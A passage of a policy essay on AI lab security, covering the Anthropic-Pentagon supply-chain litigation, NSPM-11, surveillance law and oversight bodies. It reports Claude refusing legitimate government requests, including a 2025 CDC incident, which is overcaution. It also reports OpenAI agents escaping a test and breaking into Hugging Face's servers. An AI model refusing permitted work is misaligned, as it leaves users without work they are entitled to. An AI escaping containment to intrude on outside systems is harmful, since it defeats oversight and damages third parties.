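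The 2011 law applies only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin wrote that the law covers covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered less intrusive measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished the four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

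Finally, Lin ruled that the government, having shown no emergency, should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procedures to stop buying Claude.

### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

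At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion. Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority considered this "ample support" for finding a risk.

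Lin had found the same kind of evidence less persuasive. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggested that the agency suspected sabotage. Although the incident is reasonable evidence that Claude can refuse a legitimate request, it is poor evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage a military system.

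The outcome under the 2018 law depended on whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority used ordinary definitions, under which to "manipulate" a product could mean to control it skillfully and to "deny" its use could mean to decline to allow it. The majority therefore considered Anthropic's actions without regard to its motives.

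In dissent, Henderson read the same words alongside "sabotage" and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who used deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

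Henderson has the better argument about the purpose of the law. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that puts its limits in the contract gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 rather than "an adversary," and that a system refusing an order can endanger troops whatever its maker intended.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored AI regulation. It considered the notice fair because the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and let Anthropic contest it. Katsas wrote that the president and the Secretary of War must balance the risks in national security matters (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

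### Whether both rulings can stand

The two laws are worded differently, so a judge could find without contradiction that Anthropic was not "an adversary" under one but did pose a risk under the other. The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, because both were judging the motives of the same officials in the same week.

Each explanation fits part of what happened. Hegseth had given Anthropic a deadline to accept a contract term, and if it had agreed, he probably would not have excluded it from Pentagon systems that week. Its refusal does much less to explain the orders that unrelated agencies stop using Claude and that military contractors do no business with Anthropic, which look like punishment. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, so it did not have to justify those orders.

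On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

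Anthropic's victory in California does not cancel the exclusion under the 2018 law. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some contractors may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to work out which of their projects the exclusion covers.

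Before the courts intervened, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government answered that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave that argument little weight because her March order had blocked most of the measures.

### NSPM-11 and control by suppliers

On June 5, while both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, which turned the Pentagon's complaint into a general policy. Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, prevent its use, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

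Much of this is sensible. An army should not rely on software that its supplier can switch off during a battle, and the Pentagon could meet this requirement by running its own copy of a model, as it already did with Claude. But the phrase "prevent use of" could cover a remote off switch, a model trained to refuse certain tasks or a contract that forbids them. If it covers contracts, a lab could not sell a model to these agencies and also prohibit them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans.

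Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. This includes work as a subcontractor. The memorandum does not define a pattern, so a lab cannot know how many refusals would amount to one. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the policies in section 2 will become contract requirements.

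The government could already end most contracts for its own convenience. Section 3(b) instructs officials to end contracts with disfavored labs, so an official who wants to keep working with one needs a waiver. A waiver can last at most a year, and the agency's head must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing among the possible reasons for a waiver. This should help agencies keep receiving warnings from a lab that has lost its other contracts. But some security cooperation could then depend on an exception that officials have to renew every year. Section 3(b) covers contracts, so it may not affect a lab that exchanges warnings with an agency informally.

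Section 2 also bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to "embed ideological bias." Officials could in theory use section 3(b) against a company that repeatedly helped them spy illegally, though they would be punishing it for their own agency's conduct. They could more easily use section 3(b) against a lab whose model gave answers they considered politically slanted.

### From terms of use to security help

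The dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, not government help in protecting Anthropic. No public evidence shows that officials threatened to withhold warnings about hackers or slow background checks, and some security cooperation continued. In April, Anthropic briefed agencies on its Mythos model, which can find software vulnerabilities, and later gave some agencies access. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on April 17, and news reports said the NSA had begun using the model.

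Anthropic also had leverage. Hegseth had told the company in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from," but within weeks other officials wanted something Anthropic had built. A lab with a less impressive model could not count on the same treatment.

Two of the four officials in charge of NSPM-11's security partnerships, the Secretaries of War and Energy, lead departments that took part in the break with Anthropic. They could use security help as leverage in a future dispute. If a lab relied on them for protection, a contract dispute could also affect its defenses against foreign hackers.

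Courts might act too slowly to prevent the damage. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's announcement, which is fast for a lawsuit. But a company can survive 27 days without a government contract more easily than 27 days of a serious attack without the warnings it has come to rely on.

Anthropic could also prove much of its case because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. An official who quietly stopped returning a lab's calls would leave much less evidence, and the lab, like Nacchio, would be claiming a punishment it could not document. A lab's managers might also give in to a request before any official threatened them, and the lab would then have nothing to take to court.

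The appeals court's ruling does not let the government label a lab a supply chain risk for every refusal. Under the 2018 law, the risk must involve products that agencies use or the information on them. A refusal to hand over other customers' conversations would not change how Claude works on the Pentagon's computers. But an agency could write a contract that requires a lab to report certain customers and call that term essential. If the lab refused, the government could cite the September ruling to argue that it was responding to the rejected term, not to the lab's public objections.

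Axios reports that other AI companies accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected. The Pentagon could therefore buy AI without Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance even if Anthropic won every lawsuit. One company's refusal protects people only from uses of its own models. Broader protection would require its competitors to refuse too or Congress to change the law.

The Federal Trade Commission can put pressure on a lab that has no government contracts, because it has the power to investigate businesses for unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

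The inquiry began in the summer, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, but the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. The commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon, and both companies had reported safety incidents that a consumer protection agency might reasonably examine.

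## Legal limits, oversight and transparency for AI lab security

An AI lab can refuse a government request on its own behalf, but the applicants, customers and neighbors whose names its security office handles usually don't know about the request. They depend on rules about what the lab and the agencies may do with their names. Many of the existing rules date from the scandals of the 1970s and cover the government's own files. They protect people less well when a company collects the information and volunteers it to the government.

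### Separating protection from investigation

An agency that both protects a company and investigates people can use what it learns in one job for the other. Under NSPM-11, the NSA may help defend AI labs, and it also collects foreign intelligence from American companies. A lab that shows the NSA how its network is built gives that information to an agency that may later want data from it.

A similar conflict arises over how the government handles software flaws. Guariglia (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee in June that the NSA had kept some flaws secret for its own use, and that criminals and hostile states had then exploited them. Guariglia wants the government to commit to disclosing flaws so that companies can fix them.

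No general law makes agencies keep information-gathering separate from enforcement, but aviation offers a model. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Many feared punishment, so the next year NASA, which cannot suspend a pilot's license, took over the program. NASA removes names before it circulates the lessons, though it passes on reports of crimes and accidents. It has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people tell more to an agency that cannot punish them.

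CISA could warn AI labs about hackers and advise them on securing their buildings, and bring in the FBI when it finds evidence of a crime or a foreign spy. Handing cases over would cause some delay, and dividing the work might bring back the poor information sharing of the years before September 11. Requiring CISA to pass on any specific sign of espionage at once would reduce that risk. CISA is part of DHS, which sends intelligence officers to fusion centers, so DHS would also have to keep CISA's work with the labs separate from its own intelligence work.

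### Limits on purpose, retention and reuse

The Army recorded Oppenheimer to find a Soviet agent, and his opponents used the recording against him eleven years later. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 to prevent this kind of reuse. The act generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a record about someone without that person's consent, but it has a broad exception for "routine uses," which an agency can define by publishing a notice. It protects citizens and permanent residents, so an engineer on a work visa has little protection. It also does not cover a lab's own files. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

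Different kinds of data should have different deletion deadlines. Chinese hackers were inside some American networks for at least five years, and a company that finds such intruders needs old connection records to work out how they got in. It has much less reason to keep a visitor's license plate or a rejected applicant's name for that long. An agency could keep technical details for years but delete names after six months unless someone had linked them to a specific threat.

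Deleting records on staff can also improve security, because deleted records can't be stolen. In October 2026 a group opposed to immigration enforcement said it had obtained records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors, according to DiMolfetta's *DHS personnel leak exposes contact details and sensitive job information* (2026). A stolen file on AI engineers' debts, relationships and travel would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

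Limits on reuse do less good if an agency can buy the same information. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been and which websites people visit. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Biden administration opposed the bill because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the data, and the Senate did not pass it. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) supports two other bills that would close the same gap. Scott's employer, the privacy group EPIC, worries that AI will let agencies analyze far more purchased data than their staff could read.

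Expiry dates force Congress to reconsider a power. They have worked only partly for Section 702. The 2024 deadline produced reforms, but the surveillance continued after the lapse in June 2026. An expiry date for government vetting of lab employees would be stronger if it required agencies to stop new checks and delete the names they already held.

### Files on lawful speech

Section (e)(7) of the Privacy Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The exceptions are records that the person or a statute authorizes, and records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." Agencies can exempt their files from much of the act, but not from this rule.

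Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FBI could keep a record that had been pertinent when agents collected it. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the appeals court for the western states ruled that the FBI had to justify keeping a record as well as collecting it. The FBI had to delete a 2004 assessment of the website Antiwar.com, which its San Francisco office had declined to investigate. But the court let it keep a memorandum that mentioned the site in connection with protests planned for a shareholders' meeting of the energy company Halliburton. So even under the stricter ruling, protecting a company's event can justify keeping a record about a protest.

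The Privacy Act does not cover state and local police. Their main federal limit is the regulation on police intelligence databases, 28 CFR Part 23, which requires them to have reasonable suspicion of a crime and to delete a record after five years unless they have reviewed it and confirmed that it still qualifies. They may share it only with people who need it for law enforcement, except to prevent imminent danger to life or property. These rules are sensible for an AI lab's reports too. But suspicious activity reports have a lower threshold than reasonable suspicion, and someone whose name is wrongly in a database generally cannot sue to enforce the regulation.

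The FBI follows guidelines that the Attorney General issued in 2008, which are looser than the Levi guidelines. An agent can open an "assessment," the lowest level of inquiry, for an authorized purpose without any factual basis for suspecting the person. FAS's *Protecting Civil Rights Organizations and Activists* adds that agents may search public information online before opening an assessment, without a supervisor's approval. It proposes requiring both a factual basis and a supervisor's approval. This would make it harder for the FBI to follow up vague tips, since agents often use a quick search to find out whether a factual basis exists.

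In November 2025, staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programs, reviewed the FBI's use of public information. They agreed that reading it was among the least intrusive methods, but warned that combining many public facts could reveal sensitive things about a person.

The guidelines work only if agents follow them. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that FBI field offices were making similar mistakes and that the Bureau did not share lessons from one office's reviews with the others. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) called for stronger oversight of assessments.

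Conservatives have also had reason to want these limits. In 2023, someone leaked a memo from the FBI's Richmond office that linked some traditionalist Catholics to violent extremism. *FBI Followed Catholic Priests, Continued Richmond Memo Work After Removal Order*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, reports that agents had been investigating priests and that border officers had questioned one of them twice and searched his phone. The FBI found no threat to national security and closed the investigations days after the leak. Its own guidelines had not led it to close them sooner.

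### Notice and appeal in vetting

A lab might reject an applicant because of a warning the applicant never hears about, much as William Greene lost his career because of informants he could not question. Contractors' employees with formal clearances normally receive reasons and a hearing, but judges can offer them only limited help. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that courts generally may not second-guess an agency's judgment about who can be trusted with secrets. If a lab hires a background-check company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lab to show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. An informal warning from an intelligence agency would probably trigger neither procedure.

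The government has notified people in a program with higher stakes. After the ACLU sued, it began telling Americans who asked whether they were on the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from planes. The ACLU's paper *Harris on surveillance* calls the changes "far from adequate," but they show that officials can confirm a suspicion without revealing every source.

Telling a suspected spy about an investigation could ruin it. The law could let an agency delay notice for 90 days with a judge's approval, and the lab could meanwhile move the person to less sensitive work. By contrast, the FBI let Wen Ho Lee keep his access, and he copied more files. An appeal also should not automatically preserve someone's access. The DHS inspector general reported in September 2026 that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens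 of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). DHS denied that the employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

The best evidence for allowing appeals still comes from the 1950s, when the Coast Guard had to defend its accusations against seamen at fair hearings and seldom could.

### Court approval

The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK gave the NSA their customers' messages without a court order. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 now generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from voluntarily giving the government customers' messages or account records. But a company may disclose them when necessary to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

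An AI lab could rely on the property exception to report a distillation attack. Courts have not settled how well a chatbot fits the law's 1986 categories. Congress could require a court order before a lab gives agencies the text of customers' conversations, but let the lab share internet addresses and other technical details freely. The requirement would weaken security only slightly, because a lab can close an attacker's account without sending anyone the conversations.

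Officials oppose the proposal to require a warrant before the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans, and PCLOB's staff warned in April 2026 that failing to make appropriate searches could mean missing threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These counts alone don't show whether the searches agents gave up were useful.

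Judges are a better check when someone argues against the government. The data center company that refused a Section 702 order in 2022 won its case, and Congress had to change the law publicly to reverse the result. The secret court must now hear from outside advisers in its yearly review of Section 702, according to a 2026 PCLOB staff report. But the ACLU argues that other changes in the 2024 renewal made it harder for the court to get independent advice from civil liberties experts.

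### The state of the oversight bodies

Files that never reach a judge still need to be checked, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was designed for this work. Its members and staff can read classified material. Soon after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he removed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a five-seat board that needs three members for a quorum.

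Two of the three fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both during his first term, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them. He wrote that an unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee," as reported in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. Two of the three judges on the panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, later ruled against Anthropic.

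The two members' chances of winning have since worsened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In November, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the two members, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. If they lose, Congress could create another board with the same duties, but its members would probably know that the president could fire them for a critical report.

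PCLOB still publishes reports. In a talk in early 2025, Williams said the full board had adopted a policy the previous October that lets staff finish and release reports as long as one member remains. Critics have dismissed the results. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the staff's favorable report on Section 702 a "BethCLOB report." A later report was more critical, concluding that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity" and has little effect on how the FBI uses its resources, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. The staff can therefore still criticize the FBI, at least about management, but without a quorum the board cannot investigate a politically awkward subject, such as the surveillance of AI critics, and endorse the findings.

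Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, have been weakened less but have also lost independence. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, which now share responsibility for the security partnerships with AI labs. That September a judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The DHS inspector general was not fired, and his office still examines vetting, as its report on immigration employees shows. That report faulted DHS for being too lax, but an inspector general could also investigate whether an agency was vetting too many people or keeping their files too long.

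DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties is the weakest of the three. It had helped review draft intelligence reports from fusion centers, and that review stopped nearly a third of the drafts examined in the 2012 Senate study. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 employees, saying the office had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would continue the duties Congress had assigned to the office. A much smaller staff might be able to answer some complaints, but it would struggle to review intelligence reports before they were released.

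The president has less control over the Government Accountability Office (GAO) because it works for Congress. GAO can audit a program and publish its findings, but it cannot order an agency to delete a file. Given the condition of the other oversight bodies, it is probably the best available auditor for the lab partnerships.

### Public counts of requests and reports

NSPM-11 does not require a yearly count of vetting cases. Such a count could show how many names labs submitted, how many warnings agencies returned, how many people lost jobs or access, and how many appealed. A second count could show how many reports about opponents of AI went to fusion centers and how many led to a criminal charge.

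FAS recommends something similar for surveillance technology and notes that Google already publishes every six months the number of government requests it receives for its users' data. Some AI labs publish such counts too. These counts usually cover what the government asked for, so they can miss what a company volunteered.

Agencies may object that publishing vetting numbers would help an adversary. Very small numbers might help one, since a spy who knew that a lab had submitted three names could guess whether theirs was one of them. Since 2015, companies have been able to use broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, to report how many secret national security orders they receive, and the same method would work for vetting.

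Congress and the public could debate the FBI's searches of Section 702 data because the government had to publish how many there were. Such figures still need explanation. Requests to reveal Americans' names in intelligence reports rose sharply in 2025, but agencies often make these requests to warn victims of hacking, so an increase may mean that more victims are being warned.

The government may also fail to submit reports that the law requires. In July 2026 the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect*, which is highly critical of the administration, said the administration had not given Congress a legally required report on domestic terrorism. A rule that stopped new vetting requests until the agency published the previous year's count would be harder to ignore.

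### Employees who report dangers

Insiders exposed many abuses in earlier decades by talking or taking documents. A Maine trooper reported the files his fusion center kept, and a contractor leaked documents from TigerSwan. Tighter security at AI labs will make such disclosures harder, because software that detects file theft will also detect employees copying evidence of abuse.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard these cases can be to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

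OpenAI said it had lost trust in the three researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the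 company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a legitimate rule for a good reason and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

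Existing law would probably not have settled the matter, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI's management. A 2016 federal law protects someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain safety employees at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to authorities or to managers with the power to act. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI workers who report dangers, including security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. The bill would directly help security, because an engineer who knows the weights are poorly guarded could report it without fear of being fired.

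With broader protection, a spy could pose as a whistleblower, but limiting who may receive the information reduces this risk. A lab and its evaluator could agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss and with whom, much as General Groves did when his laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos had to work together. The agreement would protect employees who followed it and give the lab a clear case against those who did not.

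Protection from retaliation also has to come quickly, because an employee who wins a complaint after three years may already have left the field. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* found in September 2026 that DHS needed to resolve its employees' retaliation complaints more promptly.

### Security help without unrelated conditions

Officials could use warnings about hackers as leverage to make a lab change its policies on surveillance or weapons. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars the government from requiring companies to share information as a condition of contracts or grants, but no similar law protects a lab that needs help under NSPM-11.

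The Constitution gives labs some protection against conditions attached to government help. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition applied beyond the funded program. A lab could argue that an agency may not require it to adopt a new policy on domestic surveillance in return for the agency blocking malicious internet addresses. But a court might treat the lab's policy as an ordinary contract term, as the appeals court in Washington did in Anthropic's case.

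More than 30 former defense officials and technology policy leaders, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, asked Congress to investigate the threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) also describes a court brief that dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic. They objected to punishing a supplier, and a ban on conditional security help would apply the same principle to a lab's defenses. Officials who share the Pentagon's view of the Anthropic dispute would probably oppose such a ban.

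A ban would have to allow reasonable conditions. An agency that shares a classified warning may insist that only cleared employees read it, and may stop sharing if the lab leaks the warning. But it should not be able to stop because the lab published an essay or refused to sell a product. The ban would be hard to enforce against an official who was merely slow to return calls. A written agreement that lists what the agency will provide, and requires notice and reasons before it withdraws anything, would give the lab evidence to show a judge. No prominent case has tested the ban in the 2015 act, so there is little evidence yet that such a rule changes how officials behave.

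### A report about an employee at a protest

Suppose a technician at an AI data center attends a peaceful Saturday rally against the site's expansion. A security manager recognizes the technician in a news video and emails the technician's name and badge photo to the state's fusion center with the message, "One of our employees attended the protest. Has access to the cooling system."

| Where the report goes | Main limit now | Whether it would stop the report |
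|---|---|---|
| From the company to the fusion center | Labor law and some states' protections for employees' politics | Usually not, since these mainly restrict punishment and interference |
| The center's criminal intelligence database | 28 CFR Part 23 | Yes, because attending a rally is not grounds to suspect a crime |
| The shared system for suspicious activity reports | Behavior must be "reasonably indicative" of planning a crime | It should, but an analyst might see a possible insider threat |
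| An analyst's inbox or a bulletin to police | The center's own policies and state law | Perhaps not |
| A DHS or FBI file | Section (e)(7) of the Privacy Act | Yes, unless officials can connect it to authorized law enforcement |
| An FBI assessment | The Attorney General's guidelines | Only if the protest is the sole reason for opening it |

The mention of the cooling system is the most important detail in the email. It is true and sounds relevant, and an FBI agent can use it to say that the assessment is about a possible saboteur rather than a protester. The same detail would be true of any technician at the site, and nobody reported most of them.

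The report could spread further through one of the FBI's roughly 280 terrorism task forces. Local officers assigned to them usually work under the Attorney General's guidelines, which Defending Rights & Dissent says are much looser than many police departments' own rules. If the technician held a security clearance, an official could also raise the report at the next review.

Surveillance can have consequences for people who are never prosecuted. People who had watched or protested immigration operations allege in a lawsuit that DHS used technology to identify them and then took away their access to faster airport screening (Fischler, 2026, *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*). If the allegations are true, DHS used the loss of a minor privilege to punish people who had committed no crime.

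A rule at the data center would stop the report most reliably. It could let the security office report threats, attempts to get unauthorized access and other specific conduct, but not attendance at a lawful event. If the office sent the email anyway, extending Part 23 to tips and emails would require the fusion center to delete it. Requiring court approval would not help, because the company volunteered the information. Notifying the technician might let them correct the record later, and a public count of the reports the center receives would rise by at most one.

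If the technician had told people at the rally how to shut down the cooling system that night, the manager should call the police immediately. None of these safeguards would prevent that call, because it would concern a specific threat.

### Whether oversight weakens security

Oversight rarely delays the most urgent defenses, though security officials may object that hackers can copy a model's weights in hours while courts and auditors take weeks. A lab can block an internet address, cancel a stolen password or disconnect a server without anyone's permission. Even the 1978 law on foreign intelligence wiretaps lets the Attorney General approve one in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days.

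Oversight takes time in slower investigations, and cautious agents may decide against a useful search. But misunderstanding the rules can also cause delay, as it did with Wen Ho Lee's computer, and ignoring them can ruin a prosecution, as the break-in at Arthur Adams's hotel room did. No privacy rule delayed Google's discovery of Linwei Ding's copying.

Guariglia argues that transparency about new flaws and threats lets other companies fix their systems before an attack. This is a good reason to disclose a flaw once a fix exists, but publishing the details earlier could help attackers.

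A harder objection is that weak security also endangers liberty. A hacker who gets into an AI lab might steal millions of private conversations along with the model weights. A foreign government could use a stolen model to search for dissidents, including those who have fled abroad. A disastrous theft might also frighten Congress into approving surveillance it would otherwise reject. Critics of the plutonium industry feared a similar reaction fifty years ago.

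The threat of hacking is a strong reason to protect AI labs, and anyone who cares about privacy should want labs to encrypt their data and limit access to model weights. It is a much weaker reason to collect more information about people, because a list of everyone who attended a rally would not keep a hacker out of a server and could itself be stolen.
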